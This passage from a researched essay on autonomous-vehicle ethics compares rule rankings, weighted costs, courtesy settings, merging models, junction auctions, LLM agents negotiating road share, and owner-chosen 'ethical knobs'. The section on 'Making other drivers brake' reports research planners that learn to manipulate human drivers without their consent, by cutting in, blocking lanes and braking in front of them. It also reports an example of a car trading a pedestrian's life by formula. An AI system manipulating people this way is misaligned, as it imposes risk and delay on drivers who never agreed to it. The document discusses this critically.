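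The cyclist's case needs four rules: avoid collisions, leave enough room, stay on the correct side and make progress. Avoiding collisions comes first, and all four paths satisfy it. Suppose that only the large gap leaves enough room, and that a car staying behind keeps a proper distance. The outcomes are then simple:

- If the lane rule outranks progress, the car stays behind, however long that takes.
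- If progress outranks the lane rule and so does clearance, the car overtakes with the large gap.
- If progress outranks the lane rule but clearance doesn't, the car overtakes with the small gap.

So if the rulebook puts the lane rule near the top, the car takes the path that came last under equal weights. Even with the rules ranked, somebody has to decide how slow a cyclist must be before the car counts as stuck, because a cyclist at 5 km/h only slows the car, whereas a parked van blocks the lane.

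A ranking of rules can favour the company as easily as a set of weights can. Another of Censi and colleagues' examples ranks collisions by liability first, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, where it would be at fault.

### When weighing and ranking disagree

In this invented example, higher scores are better and the car overtakes with plenty of room:

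| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overtake | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, overtaking scores much higher than staying behind. If the lane rule is ranked first, staying behind is preferred because it scores 1.0 on that rule and overtaking scores 0.9, and the lower-ranked rules are not considered. Staying behind would have the higher weighted sum only if the policymaker had more than five sixths of the total weight, with the other two parties sharing the remainder.

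Now suppose the cyclist is about to turn off. The driver and the cyclist might each score 0.95 if the car waits, which raises the average for staying behind to 0.97, and the car waits under both methods. The methods lead to different choices when one path does slightly worse than another on a high-ranked rule but much better on lower-ranked ones.

Weighing the rules and ranking them can give the same result if each rule is simply kept or broken. With four rules, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a strict order exactly, because breaking the first rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. Ranking becomes extreme when rules measure degrees. Ten centimetres over the line for half a second then counts as worse than ten minutes behind a bicycle. The lower rules would also hardly ever matter, because they only decide exact ties, which are rare with such measurements.

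If the car weighs the three parties' interests against each other, a long enough queue of impatient drivers can justify passing the cyclist more closely. A ranking that puts the cyclist's clearance above progress prevents this.

Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. The car could consider only paths that keep a minimum clearance, then weigh the other considerations to choose among them. Human drivers may already do something similar. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) describes how to test whether drivers' recorded choices fit a weighted sum of safety and progress or "satisficing". Satisficing roughly means accepting any path that is good enough on one count, then choosing among those paths by the other.

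### How well a ranking matches people's preferences

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, February 2026), by researchers at Berkeley and Iowa State University, tests rulebooks against human judgments. It sorts 19 driving rules into seven groups. In its baseline order, avoiding collisions comes first, followed by rules about the road itself, such as staying on the correct side, then clearance, being predictable to others, and precautions against future danger. Progress and passenger comfort come last, so a car following this order would stay behind the cyclist.

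They compared the order with an older dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had chosen between two paths. The rulebook's choice matched the human consensus for 80.9% of the pairs. That is close to the most one could expect, since the typical annotator agreed with the consensus only about 84% of the time. A machine-learning model trained on the answers did little better, at 82.3%.

This is good evidence that a simple ranking can capture much of what people want from a car, but weak evidence about overtaking a cyclist. Chang and colleagues had to leave out progress and comfort because of the dataset's limitations. They argue that including these two groups, the lowest in the ranking, would not have lowered the score, but the test still included no conflict between the driver's time and the lane rule.

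The wording of a rule also affected the results. By default, a car is on the correct side only if its whole body is. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, the rulebook's ranking of 69 pairs changed. Under this looser definition, a car behind the cyclist could put nearly half its width over the line without breaking the rule, and it might then overtake.

In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The baseline order favoured an evasive move, such as a lane change, to restore the clearance, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this preference to responsibility, since the pedestrians had caused the loss of clearance. They suggest that future rules could depend on whether the car or someone else closed the gap.

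Giving people less room when they approached the car would be a risky rule to base on one scenario. The annotators may have just disliked abrupt swerves, which can endanger others. The rule would also apply to the girl in Santa Monica and to Elaine Herzberg, who both walked into the car's path. The car shouldn't brake less because someone is to blame, though blame may be a reason not to swerve into the next lane.

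Chang and colleagues also let the order of the rules vary by scenario, keeping collision avoidance first, and agreement rose to about 86%. Some increase was inevitable, because they chose each order to fit the same preferences they then scored it against. Still, the result suggests that people don't apply one fixed ranking in every scenario. The researchers give the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to put progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

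### Claims of different strength

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) starts from individuals, whereas the two methods so far rank or weigh considerations. In its ethical valence theory, every road user has a claim on the car's behaviour, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury that person faces. The theory doesn't allow claims to be added together, so many weak claims can't outweigh one strong claim.

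This would protect the cyclist well. A car overtaking at the 30 km/h limit goes 25 km/h faster than she does, and Evans and colleagues count a collision with a pedestrian as severe above that speed difference (they give no separate figure for cyclists). Her claim to enough room would therefore beat the driver's claim to save time, and the claims of everyone queueing behind him.

But the theory applies only in a dilemma, when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. Ordinary overtaking isn't a dilemma, because the car can stay behind the cyclist without doing any of these, so its normal planner chooses what to do based on performance and efficiency. If she fell and the car couldn't stop in time, there would be a dilemma, and avoiding harm would take precedence over the solid line. Chang and colleagues describe a similar event in Austin,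 where a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car and the car swerved into the next lane.

The theory's other elements are harder to defend. Each road user also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds protecting that type of person. The sample ranking puts young pedestrians first and adult car passengers last. Evans and colleagues leave the criteria for ranking open and acknowledge that a German ethics commission forbids distinctions by age or gender.

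A "moral profile" then balances the passengers against everyone else, but its name can mislead a buyer who wants to protect pedestrians. In a simulated emergency at 15 metres per second, a car set to "risk averse altruism" runs over a pedestrian, because it puts its passengers first when every option counts as a severe risk to them. A car set to "threshold egoism" hits a wall instead. At half the speed, the two cars swap choices.

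### Finding the conflict before the car meets a cyclist

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, want developers to look for such conflicts while still designing the car. Their main example is close passing. Developers begin with cautious guesses about what each party values and model how cars and cyclists behave around each other. They search the model for situations where those values clash, show these to the people concerned, and revise their guesses until the results match what people expect.

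The discussions could reveal factors that the formulas above leave out. For example, a pass that is legal and wide enough on a dry afternoon may be unpleasant on a wet night, when the car sprays the cyclist with water. The developers can then help the car recognise that a cyclist is uncomfortable, stop it from making close overtakes, or give less weight to travel time.

The second remedy would immediately improve the Delft planner. If engineers deleted the small-gap path before scoring, the cyclist would get more room whatever weights they chose. By the arithmetic above, the planner would then probably choose the medium gap under equal weights.

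Rakow and colleagues also want designers to specify when a car may settle a conflict alone and when it must ask someone. In their motorway example, the car may trade emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow against each other. The driver accepts a trip up to 20% longer, and the car asks the driver what to do if it is at least 85% confident that the trip will exceed that limit. Under the same arrangement, a car behind a cyclist would ask the driver, who has the most to gain from overtaking.

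Rakow and colleagues suggest that people could afterwards report passes that intimidated them, and that developers could compare these reports with the car's logs. If the car recorded only distance and speed, the logs might not show what went wrong, so developers may also have to record road conditions and spray. Reporting would give cyclists some influence over the next version of the software, if they can tell which company's car it was and the company acts on their reports.

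## Merging and crossing junctions among human-driven and autonomous cars

A car on a slip road is running out of lane, and another car is level with it in the lane it has to join. If the driver in that lane slows down, she loses two seconds and the merging driver saves five. They can't talk to each other, so each has to guess from the other's movements who will give way.

Conflicts between cars at merges and crossing junctions are milder than those with pedestrians and cyclists, because the cars protect the people inside and a small misjudgment usually causes only delay and discomfort. But they happen constantly. A self-driving car must predict whether other drivers will let it in, and its developers must decide how often it lets others in.

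### How generous is the other driver?

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs her own rewards against someone else's. They write it as an angle, φ, and assume that a driver tries to maximise

*utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward*

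Rewards cover things like delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars. At 0° a driver cares only about her own reward, at 45° she cares equally about her own and the other driver's, and at 90° she cares only about the other driver's. At −45° she is competitive and counts the other driver's loss as her gain.

In the merge above, yielding changes the second driver's reward by −2 and the first driver's by +5. The second driver yields when 5 × sin(φ) is greater than 2 × cos(φ), which means tan(φ) is above 0.4 and φ is above about 22°. If yielding delayed her by five seconds and saved him only two, she would yield only at an angle above about 68°.

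A self-driving car estimates the human driver's angle from how she drives. The software calculates how a driver with each of several candidate angles would have moved, and considers an angle more likely the closer the calculated path is to the real one. This requires knowing what drivers find rewarding, which Schwarting and colleagues learned from recorded traffic with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. The software then looks for an equilibrium, as in the crossing game, to predict what the human driver will do and plan what the car should do.

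Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline assumed that every driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction method | Squared position error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Drivers respond to each other, all selfish | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Angle re-estimated throughout the merge | 0.753 |

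The main result is a 25% reduction in squared error, so the typical error in metres, which is the square root, falls by about 13%. That is still useful. Most of the improvement comes from the angle, since treating the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduces squared error by only 5%.

The angle is a less reliable guide to character. In one recorded merge, a driver first refused to make room, and the software classed her as egoistic. Three seconds later she dropped back, which raised her angle. Once the other car was in, she closed the gap and the software classed her as egoistic again. Her values probably didn't change twice in a few seconds. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than others, but those drivers had to get into a congested lane, and an observer can mistake that need for selfishness.

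In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, a self-driving car using this method waited for two egoistic drivers, then turned in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down. This is sensible for any single turn, but if every self-driving car did the same, altruistic drivers would absorb most of the delay.

### The car's own angle

Schwarting and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the self-driving car's own angle. It could be prosocial, it could depend on the situation (more competitive when merging, for instance), or the user could set it. They also want the car to be "socially compliant", meaning it behaves as other people on the road expect. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, extend this to local driving cultures and informal rules.

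Self-driving cars should be predictable, which is a good reason for them to imitate human drivers, since a car that behaves oddly may get hit from behind. But imitation also copies human faults. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic. In a city of pushy drivers, a car that matched the drivers around it would push in more often, so people there would face even more pushy driving.

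The simple justification for an angle of 45° is that a second of the passenger's time counts the same as a second of anyone else's. Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted some extra risk to themselves to benefit other road users, so they would presumably want an angle above zero, though they were asked about collisions, not delays.

The formula, as written for two drivers, leaves out everyone else. Suppose three cars are following the one that yields, and each also loses two seconds. Yielding then delays the four cars by eight seconds in total and saves the merging driver five, so a car that valued everyone's time equally would keep going. A car at 45° that considered only the merging driver's time and its own would yield and delay the cars behind it.

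Human drivers could also learn to cut in whenever they recognise a very generous car, as pedestrians might step out when they know a car will stop. Its passengers would then lose time to the least considerate people on the road. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because Schwarting and colleagues' planner must respect the same safety limits whatever the angle. Changing the angle redistributes time and comfort.

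*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five courtesy strategies and reports that courteous cars can benefit too, particularly in heavy traffic. For two of the strategies, Egoism and Altruism, traffic did better when every car was equally courteous than when courtesy varied around the same average. This is some evidence for a common standard over a separate choice by each company or owner. The study doesn't show that more altruism is always better, because in moderate and heavy traffic Egoism produced better mobility and fairness than Altruism at the same level of courtesy, though worse safety.

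A regulator could reasonably require an angle close to 45° and include the queue in the calculation. If each company chose its own angle, it would have a commercial reason to choose a low one, because its customers are the passengers rather than the people the car delays.

### Courtesy compared with what?

A number for courtesy is of little use until someone decides what counts as an inconvenience. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a penalty to the car's cost function for making another driver worse off:

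*cost = the car's own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − her cost in the comparison case)*

λ (lambda) sets how much the car cares. It receives no bonus for making the other driver better off than she would have been in the comparison case, because Sun and colleagues assume that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They try out three comparison cases:

- The self-driving car isn't there at all.
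- It is there and does everything it can to help her.
- It simply carries on as it was.

In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right while a self-driving car approaches from her left. The courteous car slows down and lets her turn if it compares her situation with an empty road or a helpful car, because going first would inconvenience her by either standard. It goes first if the comparison is with a car that keeps going, since she would then be no worse off.

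The same reasoning applies when the self-driving car is already in the lane and a human driver wants to merge. If her delay is measured against an empty road, refusing to yield delays her by five seconds, and the car yields once 5λ is greater than 2, or λ is above 0.4. This is the same threshold as before, since tan(22°) is about 0.4. If her delay is measured against a car that carries on, refusing adds no delay by definition, and the car never yields, however high λ is. A company could therefore advertise a very courteous setting on a car that never lets anyone merge.

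Neither comparison suits every situation. A driver with legal priority doesn't normally wrong anyone by keeping her speed, so "carries on" is a fair comparison when the car has priority. In a slow queue, where drivers expect to take turns, it favours the car too much. Sun and colleagues also suggest raising λ above the human level when the car has no passengers, which seems right because courtesy then delays nobody inside the car.

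### Making other drivers brake

Traditional planners predict where other cars will go and stay out of their way. In heavy traffic, this can leave a car waiting indefinitely for a gap at the end of a slip road. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, present a planner that uses the car's own movements to influence what other drivers do.

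*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a planner that models the human driver's goals, which it learns by inverse reinforcement learning. For each action the car might take, the planner predicts the driver's best response, then picks the action with the best result for the car. The paper treats this as a leader–follower game, with the car as leader.

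Suppose the car would lose four seconds by waiting to merge, while cutting in would make a human driver brake and lose three seconds. The car's planner waits if it predicts that she will keep her speed, since that would cause a crash, and cuts in if it predicts that she will brake. A planner that counts only the car's reward would cut in even if she lost 30 seconds, provided that it predicted the manoeuvre would be safe. A planner with a social value orientation above about 53° would wait to save her even three seconds.

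Sadigh and colleagues report that their planner found several such tactics without anyone programming them. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes so that she would switch to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first. In a 2018 version of the work, the car also inched forward to find out what sort of driver the other person was. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulates a car that tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If she wants to go faster than the simulation's cutoff of 23 metres per second (51 mph), the car guides her into another lane, braking in front of her in the process.

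One can object that this manipulates people who never agreed to it. The driver brakes to avoid a crash that the car has made possible, and the software chose the manoeuvre because it predicted that she would brake. Some of the researchers, including Sadigh, use the word themselves in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which notes that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the human driver's actions.

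The best reply is that nobody can drive without influencing other people. A human who indicates and edges towards the next lane is also trying to get someone to make room. A car that ignores its effect on others still affects them, though it may do so by accident, for instance by hesitating until the driver behind swerves around it. Sadigh writes that planning for these effects makes cars more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer. In one example, the car doesn't merge if it detects that the human driver is distracted.

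That safeguard matters because cutting in is safe only if the other driver reacts. It also depends on the car judging correctly, from outside, whether she is paying attention. If the car misjudges this once in 10,000 merges, a fleet that makes a million merges a day will misjudge it 100 times a day. Most distracted drivers would still notice in time, but a human who cuts in occasionally never imposes risk on that scale.

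Because a car can't ask each driver for consent at 60 mph, a more practical test is whether a manoeuvre would still work, and whether the other driver would still accept it, if she knew what the car was doing. Backing up at a junction passes easily, because it signals that she may go. Edging into a lane with the indicator on usually passes too. Blocking two lanes to move her into a third probably fails, because she would have little reason to cooperate if she knew the car had caused the obstruction on purpose.

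Including the human driver's delay in the car's cost function, as Sun and colleagues do, would rule out the worst cases, such as delaying her 30 seconds to save the car four. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company would still decide what her time is worth. Schwarting and colleagues change a different part of the method by treating both drivers as choosing at once and adjusting to each other. This removes the leader's advantage from the model, but the car might still have that advantage on a real road, because it has a model of her and she doesn't have one of the car.

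### One car that smooths the traffic

A car's influence on other drivers can also benefit the people behind it. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether one car could stop the wave.

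Researchers put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres round, which left about 12 metres of road for each. They told the drivers to follow as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up if a gap opened. Traffic waves appeared in every run, even without an obstacle. After at least 45 seconds of this, one car switched to a different way of driving while the rest carried on as before.

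The idea behind the controlled car is simple. If it drives at the average speed of the traffic, it covers the same distance in the same time as a car that keeps speeding up and stopping, but with less braking. When the car ahead speeds away, it lets the gap grow, then uses the gap to avoid stopping when that car brakes again. One of the controllers, called FollowerStopper, keeps to a chosen speed while the gap is large, slows towards the speed of the car ahead as the gap shrinks, and stops if it becomes too small. Each boundary between these zones has the form

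*gap = minimum gap + (closing speed)² / (2 × deceleration)*

where the last part is the usual braking distance.

The waves died down in all three experiments. The cars used up to 40% less fuel than when waves were present, and up to 15% more of them got round in the same time. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a wave came back when the car returned to human control at the end of one run.

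The other drivers had no more control over the smoothing car than a driver has over one that cuts in front of her, but here they benefited most, and the method would work just as well if they knew about it. The passenger gives up very little beyond the satisfaction of following closely. The biggest difficulty on a real motorway is that other drivers can move into the gap, which was impossible on the single-lane track.

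In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee, where they expected these vehicles to make up 1–3% of the cars. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single car with a suitable controller dissipated a stop-and-go wave there. This is good evidence that the effect can occur outside a circular track, but weaker evidence of how much fuel a city would save. The project aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). That paper tested the models used to estimate the project's energy savings against real vehicles on a rolling road.

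Human drivers can do some of this themselves. In one of Stern and colleagues' three experiments, a specially trained human drove the controlled car. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) tested drivers on a closed circuit before and after a training course. Afterwards, they left larger gaps and their estimated fuel consumption fell.

Automation does not guarantee smoother traffic either. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a distance from the car in front, with human drivers recorded in a line of 25 cars in Hefei, China. It concludes that the variability of human driving helps stabilise traffic. If that is right, replacing human drivers with cars that only follow the car in front well could make stop-and-go waves worse, and companies would have to design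 their cars to help the traffic behind them. Customers have little reason to pay for that, which is another argument for having a regulator.

### Booking a place at a junction

Autonomous cars could settle many of these conflicts among themselves by radio. At a junction with a reservation system, each approaching car sends a controller its path, speed and expected arrival time. The controller divides the junction into small squares and checks whether each square on the car's path will be free when the car reaches it. If so, it confirms the booking. Otherwise the car slows down and requests a later time. With enough precision, cars from different directions can pass through gaps in each other's traffic without stopping.

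Coordination like this can save time and fuel. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a field test at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, on a route with a slip road, a speed reduction zone and a roundabout. An Audi A3 that planned its speed in advance used energy 20% more efficiently than the same model with a human driver and finished the route in 17% less time. Both figures are for that car alone, so we can't tell from them whether anyone else was delayed.

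The simplest way to allocate places is first come, first served. It's easy to explain and takes no account of wealth or status. But it also disregards how many people are in a vehicle, so an empty taxi that books a moment earlier goes ahead of a bus with 40 passengers. And it favours cars that can send their requests from further away. A company could give its customers priority by fitting better radios, unless the controller ignored requests until a car was within a fixed number of seconds of the junction.

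### Paying to go first

An auction would let people with urgent trips go ahead. Each car bids for its passenger, and the highest bidder goes first and pays what the next-highest bidder offered. A passenger has no reason to bid less than going first is worth to her, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays.

In this invented example, Ann would pay $60 to save an hour and would lose five seconds by waiting. Ben would pay $12 to save an hour and would lose 20 seconds, because he would miss the next green light. Ann's five seconds are worth 8.3 cents to her and Ben's 20 seconds are worth 6.7 cents to him, so Ann wins and pays 6.7 cents. This is the better result when measured by willingness to pay, but it causes four times as much delay as letting Ben go first.

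Ben may be in as much of a hurry as Ann. His bid is lower partly because he has less money, and an auction can't separate urgency from wealth. If he lost like this at 20 junctions a day, he would spend nearly seven extra minutes in traffic. Using the single federal value of time that Goodall reports, $13.30 an hour for everyone, would reverse the result, because Ben's wait would be priced at 7.4 cents and Ann's at 1.8.

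Several changes would make the auction fairer, though each has a cost:

- The city could share the revenue equally. Ben would get back 3.3 cents, half of what his wait costs him.
- Ann could pay Ben directly. At 6.7 cents he would lose nothing and she would still be 1.7 cents better off, but Ben would then have a reason to exaggerate his bid.
- Everyone could receive the same number of priority credits each week, with no way to buy more. People would save them for urgent trips, so a bid would reflect urgency more than wealth. A courier who crosses 100 junctions a day would run out quickly.

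Equal credits seem the best of these options for ordinary trips, if the city gives buses a separate allowance for each passenger. Ambulances shouldn't have to bid.

Prices could also influence which road people take. *The Green Choice* (2019), another paper that Sadigh co-wrote, models a ride-hailing service that offers autonomous rides on several parallel roads at different prices. The service learns how much delay its customers will accept for a lower price, then sets prices that spread traffic across the roads while earning a minimum profit. Passengers who choose a slower, cheaper ride reduce congestion on the faster road for everyone else.

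The passengers who give up time in this scheme will tend to be those who most need the discount. But they choose to take part and are compensated, whereas Ben gets nothing for waiting at the junction. Whether the discount is fair depends partly on how much profit the company insists on, because other drivers benefit from the time the passengers give up.

### Drivers who cannot bid

The two schemes affect human drivers in opposite ways. In Sadigh's routing model, they pay nothing and take the quickest road available, which the pricing has made less crowded. In simulations from her related work on "altruistic" routing, where some autonomous cars take longer routes, delays fell to a quarter of those in the worst selfish outcome. Human drivers would get part of that benefit without contributing to it.

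Human drivers are likely to lose out at junctions where cars book or bid for crossing time. A person can't promise to cross a given square of the junction at an exact tenth of a second, so the controller has to show her a light and keep the crossing clear for longer. If an autonomous car needs two seconds of junction time and a human driver needs six, a controller set to get as many cars through as possible will let three autonomous cars go before her. In an auction, a car without bidding equipment can't bid. On a busy evening, she might have to wait until the traffic thins out.

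The city could enter a bid on behalf of a human driver, equal to the average of recent bids. She would get a normal share of priority without paying, which passengers who do pay may resent. But charging her would be worse, since people who keep driving older cars often won't be able to afford the new ones the system was built for.

A limit on waiting is simpler and protects more people. The controller can use any system of bookings, bids or credits, as long as nobody waits longer than, say, 40 seconds. This is a mild version of the worst-off rule, and it can cover pedestrians and cyclists, who also have no transmitter. They need the limit most, because a junction where cars pass through one another's gaps without stopping gives nobody time to walk across. The limit would reduce capacity somewhat, and at the busiest junctions it might remove much of the advantage over traffic lights.

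### Language models bargaining for the road

Human-driven and autonomous cars also conflict on a larger scale, when a city decides how much of a road each should have. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate this split, one representing all autonomous vehicles and the other all human-driven ones. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. Zhou and colleagues use the agents to study how such a negotiation might go, and don't propose that cars negotiate in traffic.

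In each round, an agent wrote down a private target and made a public claim to a share of the road. If the two public claims added up to no more than the whole road, each side got what it had claimed, and anything left over went unused. After five rounds without agreement, the road was divided in proportion to the density of each kind of vehicle. Every extra round reduced the value of the result by 10%, so the fallback was worth about two thirds of the same division agreed in the first round.

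Zhou and colleagues varied the traffic mix, told each agent to be either aggressive or fair, and gave or withheld some facts about traffic, including that human drivers need larger gaps. This made 1,080 negotiations. The results with the traffic facts were:

| Instructions | Negotiations that reached agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% | 3.8 |
| Human-driven side fair, autonomous side aggressive | 55% | 2.8 |
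| Autonomous side fair, human-driven side aggressive | 84% | 1.8 |
| Both fair | 99% | 1.1 |

When both agents were fair, they nearly always agreed but often left road unused, because each claimed too little. Only 73% of their agreements used more than 80% of the road, compared with 98% of the few agreements between aggressive agents. Similarly, two polite drivers leave a junction unused while each waves the other through.

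Aggressive agents had the most trouble reaching agreement when the two kinds of vehicle were equally common, and succeeded in only one of 15 such negotiations. When they did agree, the division was closer to equal than the mix of vehicles in traffic. Autonomous vehicles got about five percentage points more than their proportional share when they were the minority and about nine points less when they were the majority.

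The agents could also bargain badly. In one negotiation, autonomous vehicles had a density of 0.7 and human-driven ones 0.2. By the last round, the autonomous side had lowered its claim from 85% of the road to 65%, while the human-driven side had raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The fallback then gave human drivers 22%. Their agent could have had 35% by asking for it, because the autonomous side's final claim left that much of the road free.

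Agreement was much more common when the autonomous side was the fair one, so it seems to matter which side is fair. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The aggressive autonomous agent facing a fair opponent was told to get as much road as possible "even if this harms" human-driven vehicles. The aggressive human-driven agent had a milder instruction, to get as much as possible even if it reduced the other side's share. The human-driven side could also use the traffic facts to argue for more road. Without those facts, agreement when only the human-driven side was fair rose from 55% to 70%.

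Zhou and colleagues used a single model and ran each setting only three times. They list both among the study's limitations and caution that other models or prompts might behave differently. The study is even weaker evidence of what real drivers would accept, because no drivers took part and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined how hard each side would push.

The fallback rule also involves a decision about fairness. With 60 autonomous cars and 30 human-driven ones, dividing the road by number of vehicles gives human drivers a third of it. If each human-driven car needs one and a half times as much space as an autonomous one, dividing by need gives them 43%. Dividing by number of people might give a different share from both, since an empty robotaxi and a full minibus each count as one vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists had no agent in the negotiation, so no share of the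 road was left for a crossing or a cycle lane.

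## Letting the owner choose how the car treats others

A company that doesn't want to decide how considerate its cars should be can let each car's owner decide. Schwarting and colleagues suggested this for merging, and the Delft planner that takes spoken requests already lets a passenger raise the car's target speed. But the owner's setting also affects people who didn't choose it. Surveys suggest many people want other owners to choose considerate cars but would prefer a more protective one for themselves.

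### What people approve of and what they would buy

The best-known evidence comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* the following year. They ran six online surveys of US residents and paid each participant 25 cents. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper from Science in the Classroom, 1,928 people took part. Most questions were about a car that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger.

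| Study | People | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should the car kill one passenger or ten pedestrians? | 76% thought sacrificing the passenger more moral |
| 2 | 451 | Does the number of pedestrians matter? | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Would you buy the car, with a relative on board? | 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
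| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points does a self-sacrificing car deserve? | 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | 70 for its morality, but average support for a law was below 50 |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | 21 with the law, 59 without it |

The scores in studies 3 to 6 are medians on scales that run to 100, except for the average in study 5. Study 4 is the most informative because the same people judged the same car as a moral choice, as someone else's car and as their own, and rated it lower only as their own. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's restraint without showing any themselves.

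The dilemma may be milder than the paper's title suggests. People weren't eager to buy even the protective car. Kahl (2021) adds in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and that most cars carry only the driver.

Participants in the surveys also knew exactly who would die. Kahl describes a later experiment by Meder and colleagues that removed this certainty. A car could brake in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve, with a 50% or unknown chance of hitting a bystander. When both risks were 50%, more people wanted the car to stay in its lane than to swerve, although the expected number of deaths was the same. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, they wanted a self-driving car to stay in its lane even if it had an 80% chance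 of hitting the pedestrian. The experiment doesn't retest the social dilemma, because the passenger was in no danger, but it suggests that support for minimising deaths depends partly on knowing the outcome, which is never certain in real driving.

Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted a higher risk to themselves when they imagined being inside the car. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier surveys, because Krügel and Uhl asked how the car should drive, while the gap in Bonnefon and colleagues' results appears when people say what they would buy.

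### The cost of a rule that puts buyers off

If owners won't choose considerate cars, a government could require them. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule might lead to more deaths. Self-driving cars could prevent many ordinary crashes, and people who refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them would keep driving themselves.

Let *D* be the deaths that self-driving cars prevent through ordinary safe driving if everyone buys one, and *d* the further deaths they prevent by minimising casualties when a crash is unavoidable. If a share *s* of people buy the car without the rule and a smaller share *r* buy it with the rule, the rule costs lives when

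*r × (D + d) < s × D*.

Unavoidable choices between passengers and pedestrians are rare, so *d* is probably tiny compared with *D*. If *d* is 1% of *D*, the rule does more harm than good if it deters more than about one buyer in 100. In study 6, the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 to 21. If sales fell in the same proportion, the rule would save lives only if *d* were nearly twice *D*, which is hard to imagine.

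This is a good argument against making sacrifice compulsory, though we can't tell from the survey how far sales would fall. Participants had just read about a car killing them, sometimes along with their child, and few people buying a car would have that in mind. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that they measured opinion at the start of a public debate and that it may change.

The argument is much weaker for ordinary driving. A rule about speed or following distance affects every trip, so it could prevent many more deaths than a rule about rare dilemmas. The owner would also give up some time, not her life, so such a rule should deter fewer buyers.

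### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, in *The Ethical Knob* (2017), propose letting the person in the car choose whom it favours in an unavoidable crash. Their knob has an altruist setting that favours people outside the car, an egoist setting that favours the passengers, and an impartial one in between. The manufacturer is responsible for carrying out the user's choice, and the user bears the moral burden of that choice.

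One can write the knob as a number *k* between 0 (altruist) and 1 (egoist), with 0.5 as impartial:

*cost = k × expected harm to passengers + (1 − k) × expected harm to others*

Suppose that braking leaves a 60% chance of killing a pedestrian, while swerving into a wall has a 30% chance of killing the passenger. If *k* is the weight the owner gives to the passenger's life and 1 − *k* the weight given to each pedestrian's, the car swerves when 0.3*k* is less than 0.6(1 − *k*), which means when *k* is below two thirds. A mildly selfish owner, with *k* slightly above one half, would therefore still have a car that hits the wall. If ten pedestrians each faced that 60% risk, the car would swerve for any *k* below about 0.95. Only an owner who set *k* close to 1 would be choosing to protect herself at almost any risk to others.

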